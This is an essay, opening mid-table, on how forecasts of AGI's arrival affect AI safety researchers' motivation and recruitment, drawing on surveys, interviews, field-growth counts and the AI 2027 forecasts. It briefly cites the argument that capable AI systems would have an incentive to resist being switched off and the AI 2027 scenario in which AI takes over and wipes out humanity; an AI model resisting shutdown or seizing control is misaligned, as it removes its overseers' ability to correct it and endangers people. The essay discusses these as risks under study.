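| 5 years | 35 | 99% | 45 | 4.5 |
| 20 years | 50 | 96% | 31 | 3.0 |
| 40 years | 70 | 80% | 15 | 1.2 |
| 60 years | 90 | 20% | 4 | 0.1 |

The last column is 10% of the product of the two before it. The personal loss is almost three-quarters smaller if AGI is 40 years away instead of 5. The loss to future generations is the same in every row.

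A reader of *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* thought that someone who survives the arrival of AGI by a few years could probably live for as long as they liked. If AGI gave every survivor another thousand years, the expected loss would be 99 years for an arrival in 5 years and 80 for an arrival in 40. The date would then make little difference to a person's self-interest, unless AGI was so far off that they would probably die of old age first. A researcher who believes this might not be put off by a forty-year delay, although she would also have a personal reason to want AGI sooner.

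Neither version makes self-preservation a good reason to choose the job, because one person changes the risk so little. Suppose a researcher's whole career lowers the 10% by a thousandth of a percentage point, which would be an enormous achievement. On the ordinary lifespans in the table, she would gain about four hours of expected life if AGI is 5 years away and about one hour if it is 40 years away. Both gains, and the difference between them, are too small to affect whether anyone takes the job or leaves it.

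The post's author knew this, and said it probably didn't make sense to work on AI safety for purely selfish reasons. In a comment, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist described working on it because of the good it would do, but also wanting to see it from perspectives that "better feed in to my motivation system". This person does the work for one reason but draws motivation from another, so if AGI were known to be decades away, they might stay in the job but work less hard.

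The quality of researchers' work might fall less than the hours they put in. One reader worried that people who dwelt on their own deaths would become less playful and imaginative, and so worse at a problem nobody yet understands well. If so, a researcher who stopped being frightened could lose some drive but have better ideas.

### Starting early on a distant danger

Shlegeris considers fifty years a long time partly because he doubts that early research helps. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks a distant date is no reason to wait. In one of the interviews behind Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, he imagined an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067 and argued that nobody would put off thinking about it until 2066. He had made the same point in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts, the book imagines an alien civilisation that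 emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an out-of-office reply.

The asteroid analogy is persuasive about whether to care, but less so about how much early work can achieve, because acting early makes an asteroid easier to deflect and may not help as much with AI. A push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 300 kilometres off course in a year and, ignoring the details of its orbit, about 12,600 kilometres in forty years, which is nearly the width of the Earth. An earlier push can therefore be smaller. Astronomers can also see the asteroid, whereas nobody has yet designed the AGI of 2067.

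Garrison Lovely interviewed people in the field for *MIT Technology Review* and asked whether they still felt the same urgency as before. David Krueger, an AI professor, argued that international coordination on AI would itself take decades. If Krueger is right, even an AGI forty years away may leave little time to spare, whatever its design. But coordination is more the work of diplomats and policy researchers than of someone who runs experiments on neural networks.

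Shlegeris had two arguments for early technical work. The first was that researchers can study easier versions of the problem. He imagined having an infinitely fast computer on a USB stick, and admitted that he wouldn't know how to use it safely to find a drug for a disease. Aligning a real AI system can't be easier than that, so solving the easy version might be a step towards solving the real one, and failing would be a useful warning. The second argument, which he said accounted for most of his confidence, came from computer security. Engineers who want an operating system with no security holes do much better if they plan for it from the start, because early decisions about how to write the software can make it far easier or harder to prove that it's safe.

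Barnett found neither convincing. He thought someone in 2010 who tried to describe the AI of 2020 would mostly have said things of little use for aligning it, and he saw no reason to expect better predictions over a longer period. Safety engineering, in his view, usually depends on small details that engineers can't learn until they have a design, and easier versions of the problem leave those details out. He knew of no real system that had needed extensive abstract reasoning in advance to make it safe, and he suspected that even in computer security, people could have worked out the mathematics while building the machines.

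Shlegeris conceded much of this. He said many safety researchers think that research done in the year someone builds AGI will be five or ten times as important as research done now. He couldn't name anyone who had usefully solved a technical problem twenty years before it arose. The closest example was cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, and he thought the cryptographers had worked on that because they enjoy hard theoretical problems. If so, they weren't motivated by when quantum computers would arrive.

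One reader replied that most breakthroughs build on decades of quiet work, so researchers in the last years before AGI will know more only if somebody has spent the earlier years learning it. They will also need teachers. If a late year of research is worth ten early ones, a researcher who trains two successors may do more good than one who proves a theorem, even if AGI is forty years away. A student at the talk warned that a movement that starts too soon and fizzles out could be harder to restart when it matters.

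### The aliens and the meteors

In June 2024, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over a similar question, this time because of doubts about the technology. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had said in an interview that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would not lead to AGI. His main evidence was a set of visual puzzles that were easy for people and hard for the models of the time. Those scores are long out of date, but the debate is still useful because it was about what safety researchers should do if he was right that the apparent route to AGI would not work.

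JWS, a pseudonymous forum member who doubted short timelines, concluded in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* (2024) that AI safety would lose its claim to be overwhelmingly valuable. Without language models as a guide, JWS argued, people would have very little idea what AGI would look like, and so very little idea how to make it safe. Barnett made the same objection, but JWS went further and said effective altruists should reconsider how much money and status they gave the field.

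Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who also expected language models to stall, disagreed. He asked readers to imagine that immensely capable aliens are almost certainly coming to Earth, but nobody knows when and hardly anybody is preparing. A scientist announces that some dots in the sky are the aliens, five to ten years away, and interest soars until the dots turn out to be small meteors. Byrnes argued that the scientist's mistake is no evidence against preparing for aliens, because it puts everyone back where they were before the announcement. He also named work that researchers could do without using language models as a guide, such as planning for AGI built on principles like those of the human brain, and explaining the risks to people who dismiss them.

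JWS answered that nobody had any sign of aliens to begin with. If a telescope showed that the dots were meteors, JWS would be upset to see people still asking for money to build an anti-alien laser instead of buying bednets against malaria. Another commenter asked whether JWS's crux was that AGI had less than a 10% chance of arriving within fifty years, the threshold Shah had named in 2020. JWS felt too uncertain to give a number. The commenter thought it would be hard to find a more important existential risk than AI even on fairly long timelines, though technical safety work might then compare poorly with other ways of making AI go well.

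Byrnes's allegory counters the claim that one failed forecast settles the matter. It doesn't show that the earlier position justified the work, and he and JWS started from different beliefs on that point. They also weren't really arguing about a late AGI, since Byrnes noted that Chollet himself expected AGI between 2038 and 2048, slightly earlier than a prominent forecast with a median of 2050 that safety researchers often cited.

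Byrnes could also appeal to the small chance of an early arrival. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, another essay on the forum, does this by allowing at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. People who learned that the aliens were fifty years away would have to rely on Russell's argument or Krueger's instead.

The allegory also includes a crowd of newcomers, whom neither side discussed. They arrive when the scientist announces the dots, and they are interested in the dots in particular. Byrnes worried about aliens before the announcement and keeps worrying after the dots turn out to be meteors. The newcomers came because of the five-to-ten-year warning, so unless they have since picked up his reasons for worrying, they now have a good reason to leave.

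## Recruitment: interviews with 97 AI researchers and the growth since ChatGPT

In Byrnes's allegory, newcomers turn up because a scientist says the aliens are five to ten years away. It is hard to tell how many people joined AI safety because they heard AGI was near, since the field grew fastest in years when funding and jobs were also increasing. Some of the best early evidence comes from interviews about AGI with AI researchers, most of whom hadn't joined the field, before ChatGPT made AGI a common topic.

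### Ninety-seven conversations in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates picked 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

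The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when, if ever, there would be very general systems, perhaps able to replace all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. Gates then put two arguments to each researcher. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or interfering with their goals. Gates also asked about 55 of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Five to six months later, Gates emailed most of the 97 to ask whether the interview had changed anything.

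Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point in the interview that AGI would arrive eventually. Of these, 32% put it within 50 years, 40% between 50 and 200 years away, and 18% more than 200 years away, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer. So only about a quarter of everyone interviewed put AGI within 50 years.

Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Four said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 years, and only two said less than 50. Gates and a colleague checked four of these transcripts and found that the estimate came after the "never". An hour of friendly questions could therefore change some researchers' minds about whether AGI would ever happen.

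Gates concluded that researchers rarely worried about the risk from AGI unless they thought AGI would happen, and that those who expected it sooner were more interested in doing alignment research. Researchers who accepted the two arguments nearly always expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected the arguments. Expecting AGI soon might make a researcher more willing to listen, but it wasn't enough to persuade them. Some thought that ordinary testing would catch the problems, or that people have alignment problems too and the world copes.

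Of the 55 researchers with a recorded answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask people who had dismissed AGI or the arguments, so the true share was probably lower. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The others mostly said that they had different skills and priorities, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Gates came to suspect that many people had understood the question as whether they had room for a project like this, close to what they already did, which has little to do with when AGI might arrive.

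Three of the 97 were already doing alignment research. All three expected AGI within 50 years, accepted both arguments and worked in universities. Three people are too few to show that nobody joins without expecting AGI that soon. Even if only 40% of alignment researchers had expected it within 50 years, three picked at random would all have expected it about one time in sixteen. The arguments may have influenced these three more than their timelines did. In 2022, "within 50 years" meant any time up to 2072, so all three may have thought AGI was decades away when they took up the work.

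Gates's follow-up is more interesting because it asked what people had done. Of the 86 researchers contacted, 82 replied. About half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or roughly a dozen people, said it had led them to do something new at work. Neither the researchers' expected dates for AGI nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted who would do something new. None of the 13 who had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research reported doing so.

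A dozen people are too few to rule out a real effect of dates, and the email was only a yes-or-no question, so "something new" could be quite small. Still, this is a rare comparison of what AI researchers said about safety work with what they did later, and the two hardly matched.

### Too far away, or too unfamiliar

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives a different reason why so many AI researchers stay out of safety: they don't know the subject. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

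The expected date mattered to many of them. Of those who answered, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18 on that statement, people in industry 2.93, and safety researchers 1.86. But 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So at least 19% agreed with both statements, which suggests that some researchers think their profession should be concerned about the danger even though they don't yet think it is worth worrying about themselves.

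The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the field's ideas. For 63%, "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the reasoning behind Gates's second argument, was either new or known only by name. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves), 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI safety comes from not having read the research.

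That could be right, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample and whose job is to know the vocabulary and worry about the risk. And someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to read about the risk, so expecting AGI late could cause the ignorance. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* examines a larger survey of AI researchers from 2022, which has the same problem. The researchers who had thought most about human-level AI were the most concerned, but they may have thought about it because they were concerned.

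Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four texts to read. One was an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of powerful AI arriving within a few years. Another was a WIRED news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents became slightly more worried after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and Aschenbrenner's extract did not clearly raise worry more than the news article did.

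This is weak evidence against both explanations, since neither urgency nor information changed many minds. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading conveys little of either. The near date also put some people off. One respondent, who had apparently read Aschenbrenner, compared his reasoning to old predictions that computers would match human intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as the brain has neurons.

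### Growth before and after ChatGPT

Far more people work on AI safety now than when Gates did the interviews. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of about 40% a year. Technical research grew from 300 to 600, and policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500.

The 2025 figures are what the author calls an intuitive guess for each organisation, made after checking team web pages, LinkedIn and published research. A commenter noticed that each new count had revised the earlier years upwards, and thought the latest might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. If the 2022 figure was too low by a larger factor than the 2025 one, the field has grown more slowly than 40% a year. The analysis's own fitted growth rate for technical staff is 21% a year, but it assumes that every organisation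 has always been its present size, which understates past growth.

Founding dates are more reliable. Counting the organisations in the analysis's two lists by the year they began gives this:

| Founded | Technical research | Policy, governance and advocacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2020 | 13 | 17 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021–22 | 23 | 6 |
| 2023–24 | 25 | 18 |
| 2025 (part of the year) | 5 | 2 |

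ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The surge in technical organisations had begun nearly two years earlier, and new ones appeared at almost the same rate in the two years after ChatGPT as in the two years before. Groups that started and quickly failed are probably missing from the list, which would make the earlier years look quieter than they were. The number of new policy organisations tripled, so ChatGPT does seem to mark a change there. Several of the new organisations are government bodies. The European AI Office and the British and American AI safety institutes account for 85 of the 489 non-technical staff on the list.

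Forecasts don't fit this neatly. Field cites a survey of AI researchers, from a 2022 paper, in which the median forecast for human-level AI was 2060. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047. So the technical surge began while typical AI researchers still expected to wait about forty years. The founders of these organisations presumably expected AGI much sooner. Their forecasts are the ones that would matter, but nobody recorded them.

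### More applicants than places

Applications are a more direct measure of recruitment than staff numbers, which depend on budgets. The best figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. It began with a pilot for about five people. In summer 2022, the first time anyone could apply, it accepted 33% of applicants. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, according to its co-executive director Ryan Kidd in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026). MATS made about 120 offers, and 108 people accepted. It called that cohort its largest so far and has since moved from two programmes a year to three.

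Even if the number of places had not grown, a fall in the acceptance rate from 33% to 4.3% would mean nearly eight times as many applicants in three years. Kidd gave a slower rate in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said applications were rising by 40–70% a year, which would multiply them by five at most over three years, so either most of the rise came early or applicants were counted differently. Kidd said applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses in AI safety, were growing by about 370% a year, probably because of its excellent marketing. The number of people working in the field was growing by only about 25% a year.

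MATS could lose many of its applicants and still fill its places. If news that AGI was decades away put off half of the 2,200, there would still be nine applicants for every offer. If it put off nine in ten, 220 people would compete for 120 offers, and mentors would have to take more than half of them.

The quality of recruits would fall long before their number did. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that safety organisations have the money to hire but find it extremely hard to get people who are good enough, especially people who could soon lead a team. These people also have the best offers elsewhere, so if they are in the field because they think AGI is close, they might leave, and losing a few dozen could hurt more than losing a thousand other applicants.

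It isn't clear how many of the applicants care when AGI arrives. MATS asks about motivation on its first form, but its main score in 2026 for people applying to do experimental work was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills, with no points for concern about AGI. A commenter under *AI safety undervalues founders* complained that half of the fellows in recent cohorts finished the programme unable to explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this was wrong, though he agreed that fellows now spend much more time on experiments and less on strategy. Someone who had attended two cohorts said that most fellows were very concerned about the risk, but a few seemed never to have thought about it. Those few can't have come because they expected AGI soon, so a later date wouldn't drive them away.

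### A careers charity changes course

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, recruits for AI safety. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, and would do little or no research on careers in other fields. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives as its first reason that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of the charity's staff would have predicted five years before.

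80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, when most of its staff evidently expected AGI later. The earlier date didn't alter that ranking, but it changed how much of the charity's effort went to AI, and therefore what its readers and podcast listeners would hear about. A reader who doesn't care about dates might still end up in AI safety because 80,000 Hours cares about them, and might never hear of the field if the charity's forecast moved back to 2070.

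It is less clear that 80,000 Hours would reverse its strategy. The charity planned to look for signs that the strategy was failing, including news about the likely path of AI, but set a fairly high bar for changing course. A forum reader, untanglerfish, wanted a firmer promise that the charity would return to its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated test by 2030. Without such a rule, an organisation that has hired people for their knowledge of AI may find reasons to carry on.

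The change came too late to explain much of the field's growth. The 2025 count appeared only six months after the announcement.

### What else changed

Pay has risen a great deal since MIRI's early fellows worked for room and board. In 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a junior engineer joining a safety team at a leading AI company could expect around $350,000 a year, with no pay cut for working on safety, and that METR paid upwards of $300,000 for most of its roles. MATS offers its fellows a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing for a summer. Ben West, a member of the effective altruism community who has worked on AI safety projects, estimated that effective altruists made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but more than 80% of the people on the scrappiest projects he had worked on. That is one person's impression, but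 it fits the idea that good salaries attract people who wouldn't have come for the cause alone.

Public attention grew too. Commenting on Koehler's memo *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025), Eli Rose, who funds AI safety work, wrote that there were far fewer concrete proposals for avoiding an AI catastrophe in 2020. At that time, Rose added, it seemed to take effective altruism just to get people thinking about such a catastrophe. Another reader remarked that people no longer need to be effective altruists, or "weird enough", to see why AI safety matters.

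Safety researchers also gained systems to experiment on. In 2011 they had to reason about machines that didn't exist, whereas a student today can test a capable language model in an afternoon. At the time of Kidd's interview, most MATS fellows spent much less than the $12,000 of computing the programme allowed them. Access to such models removes the obstacle many of Gates's interviewees described in 2022, when they asked for specific technical problems close to their own work and for examples in current systems.

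Urgency looks less important when the growth of AI safety is compared with that of the rest of AI. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, while estimates for safety run from about 20% to 40%. Safety would therefore have grown about as fast as it did if it had kept a constant share of the AI industry, even without fear of an early AGI. But nothing guaranteed it a constant share, and without that fear it might have fallen behind.

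Urgency is also hard to separate from other causes, because better models contributed to most of these changes. They led people to expect AGI sooner, but they also attracted investors, made governments worry and gave researchers something to study. Urgency clearly influenced 80,000 Hours and, through it, some of the people who took its advice. It probably also helped to persuade donors and founders. Beyond that, the growth figures don't show how much of the rise urgency caused, and it may not have caused most of it. Some of what brought people in would remain if they learned that AGI was decades away. Researchers would still have the models to study, though salaries would last only as long as companies and donors kept paying them.

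### Recruiting without an early date

An organiser in the Philippines asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether AI safety could recruit people without convincing them that AGI would arrive this century. The organiser had just interviewed a leading Filipino AI professor who was sure it wouldn't. The professor still wanted to work on making AI models explainable, which seemed useful for safety.

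The question got two answers. In one, a reader listed arguments that don't depend on AGI arriving soon: AGI might come this century even if it probably won't, it will probably come eventually, preparing for it will take a lot of research, and very few people are doing that work. The reader added that they could probably convince people of a significant chance of AGI this century anyway, so they didn't seem to feel much need for an alternative argument.

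The other answer quoted Andrew Critch, a safety researcher who thought the approach had already worked, perhaps too well. Critch suggested reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from 2016, while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous. The paper still makes perfect sense, because its problems, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, matter for ordinary machines. Critch credited such work with making safety a normal topic among AI researchers. But people who feared extinction had begun using "safety" as a euphemism for preventing it, and that meaning got confused with the ordinary one.

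Evidence that the approach works is indirect but mostly encouraging. In Field's survey, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, while 42% thought AGI was too distant to worry about. Gates advised recruiters to offer concrete projects close to a researcher's existing work instead of general philosophical ideas. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, Marius Hobbhahn reached similar conclusions after talking to more than 100 academics about AI safety as a doctoral student. He recommended explaining the problem without trying to convert anyone, and sending people papers that academics already respected.

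None of this shows that people recruited without being told AGI is close go on to do safety research for years. No one seems to have tested this, though a programme with thousands of applicants could do so fairly cheaply. It could advertise to one random group with a warning that AGI is close and to another with an interesting technical problem, then compare who applies and who is still working in the field five years later.

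People who expect AGI to come late might find, after joining the field, that its priorities assume it will come early. The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked Kidd whether someone who expected AGI in 2063 would be isolated. Kidd said there was plenty of room for such a person's research, but his reason was that AI systems might soon be able to do decades of slow work in a short time, so it was worth starting that work now for them to finish. This is a good argument for funding the researcher if AGI comes sooner than she expects, but if she is right about 2063, she will have to do most of the work herself and would need a different reason to start.

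The professor in the Philippines had one, since he already believed that AGI wouldn't come this century and wanted to do the research anyway. But he wanted to understand AI models in general, so Critch's worry applies to him. He might spend a happy career making AI easier to explain without ever working on the problems that frighten people about AGI.

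## When forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened again in 2026

Counts of applicants and new organisations are weak evidence of whether people already in AI safety lose motivation when AGI seems further off. In 2025, some of the field's best-known forecasters moved their dates for AGI later by two to four years, then moved them earlier again in 2026. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the question, though the change was small and didn't last.

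### AI 2027 and what its authors expected

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells a story with specific dates about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents are clumsy in 2025, take over the company's programming by early 2027, and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and another author, Thomas Larsen, had done safety research at MIRI. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

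Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A forecast's most likely year can differ a lot from its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance first passes 50%. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining this distinction.

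### GPT-5 and the longer forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model made him feel "useless relative to the AI". According to Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, technical bugs and the sudden withdrawal of OpenAI's older models overshadowed whatever progress GPT-5 had made, and many people felt it was a step backwards in daily use.

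Forecasts lengthened in 2025 even though AI progress sped up, because forecasters had thought it might speed up more. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that this length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. But he had seen reasonably good arguments for much faster progress, perhaps reaching eight-hour tasks by that August, and this hadn't happened.

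Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, talked to Greenblatt that month and moved his own median to the end of 2029. In December the group published a new forecasting model, and the two men's medians moved later again. The dates below come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the change of about a year and a half announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

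| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Researchers probably care less about the date of AGI than about how long they have to wait for it. Kokotajlo's median was a little over three years away in April 2025 and nearly five in January 2026. Lifland's wait grew from about six years to nine. The extra time is useful for finishing a project, but it hardly affects most of the motives that depend on the date. For example, on the round figures used earlier for a 30-year-old, moving AGI from three years away to five lowers the expected loss of life by only about 4%, so even a field motivated entirely by fear for oneself would have had almost no reason to relax.

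Some people became more alarmed as the forecasts lengthened. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article by Matteo Wong in *The Atlantic* published the same month as GPT-5, described prominent advocates as becoming fatalistic. Soares, the head of MIRI, told Wong that "we've run out of time" to put good enough technical safeguards in place. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, thought the world was two years from something it could lose control over. Neither seems to have been much reassured by the disappointment with GPT-5. Soares had also given up on one kind of work because he thought there was too little time for it, and he might have returned to it if he had known AGI was decades away.

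### Twenty interviews

Lovely interviewed 20 AI safety and governance researchers and campaigners for *MIT Technology Review*, which published a selection of the interviews in December 2025. The interviewees included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; and Russell, Krueger and Kokotajlo.

Most of them told Lovely that their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year. Obsolete describes them as somewhat relieved and still deeply committed. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher. Politics bothered them. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's lead official on AI, had said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and a White House colleague had called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Kokotajlo called their posts "deranged and/or dishonest"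 and thought that AI policy was getting worse.

Ladish's relief suggests that the date affected how these people felt, but their reasons for working seem to have changed much less. Russell, whose asteroid argument works for any date, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Toner made the most specific commitment, saying that if AGI were possible at any time in even the next 30 years, "we should have a lot of people working on this." She was describing how many people should work on the problem, which doesn't tell us whether they would, or whether she would be one of them. Her statement also covers AGI that might arrive at any time within 30 years, so someone who knew it would take the full 30 could agree with her and still do something else for a decade.

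Hinton barely mentioned dates in his answer. The biggest change he had seen was that people who are hard to dismiss, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, now said AI was dangerous. He and Schmidt had recently met a member of China's Politburo to make sure he understood the danger, and Hinton thought he did. A campaigner who feels that powerful people are starting to listen has a reason to carry on even if AGI is forecast to arrive later.

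The interviews are weak evidence about the rest of the field. The magazine had chosen some of the movement's biggest names, who had spent years telling the public that AI was an emergency. Saying in print that they had lost their enthusiasm because of two more years would have been embarrassing and would have helped Sacks. A junior researcher with a good offer from a bank has far less to lose by drifting away, and no magazine would interview them about it. The interviews do count against the idea that any lengthening at all deflates people, since the twenty interviewees mostly sounded glad of the time and annoyed with Washington rather than weary.

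### Few signs in what people did

If the longer forecasts had discouraged many people, safety organisations might have lost staff, cut hiring or had trouble raising money between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. There seems to be no record of this happening widely. The few figures from around that time, such as MATS's rising applications and record summer cohort, suggest growth.

But the AI Futures Project replaced its longest forecasts after only about three months. A foundation that sets its budget once a year could have read both the January forecast and the April one before it moved any money. And a researcher who lost interest in December might have started looking for other work in February and found it in the summer, after the forecasts had changed direction. Nobody counts departures month by month, so a handful of people leaving for this reason would go unnoticed.

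The AI Futures Project does not appear to have slowed down. It graded its scenario in February 2026, updated its forecasts in April, and then published a long plan for handling AI, called *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a proposal on American regulation. Its next forecast was late because of what the group called the "crunch" to finish the plan. But this is a very small sample, and a group that exists to forecast AGI has work to do whether its forecasts lengthen or shorten.

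Other things changed in the same months. In the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reader asked one of the forecasters how his estimate of the chance of catastrophe had changed. He answered that over the past few years bad news about governance had roughly cancelled out good news about technical safety. Compared with 2022, he expected less competent people to build AGI, and in more haste, but he also thought researchers had a decent chance of getting an honest AI that could help with alignment. Someone who heard that AGI would come later could have stayed just as motivated because the politics had got worse, so the political news may have hidden some of the effect of the longer forecasts.

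### The dates move back

The April 2026 update mainly concerned the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's measurements, so both men now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, and he cut that to one year.

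The group also compared its scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put the pace at 70–90% and shortened the forecasts slightly again.

One of the August methods shows how easily such dates move. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making software engineers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain (the speed-up minus one) must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The AI Futures Project also worked out a doubling time of 3.6 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, though it suspected that the staff were overestimating.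 That figure gives November 2027. Changing one uncertain number therefore moves the forecast by half a year. Anyone who follows this work knows that a forecast that has moved later can move earlier again, so it would be rash to change careers over such a shift.

Three months later the forecasts moved much further. METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI had made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive August forecast had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Lifland and colleagues noted that this put the speed-up about five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that AI able to replace human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, so the group's new forecast of 2027 brought his date forward by about a year.

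The earlier dates visibly changed how some people worked. The group had held its August update until it had a better model, but in November it published in a hurry, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to Mowshowitz, who worried that some people were overreacting, Christiano gave three days of talks and warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. This burst of activity came within days of the news, whereas news of a later date had mostly produced relief. Later dates may still affect effort in ways that are harder to see, because people publish their alarm but rarely record taking a weekend off after a reassuring forecast.

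### From 2070 to 2027 and back a little

A shift of a few years is a poor test of how researchers would react if AGI were decades away. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved much further, though mostly toward earlier dates. He began following AI around 2013 and thought that AGI within his lifetime was plausible. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the AI Futures Project translates into a median of roughly 2070. By early 2020 the chance was 40% and the implied median about 2050. That November he gave a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. That point could come before AGI, so part of the jump may be a change in what he was forecasting. By the end of 2022 his median for AGI was 2027.

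In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario that held up surprisingly well. About a year later OpenAI hired him for its policy team, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. He held his shortest forecast for most of his time at OpenAI and planned his finances around it. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because by then AGI would be as likely as not.

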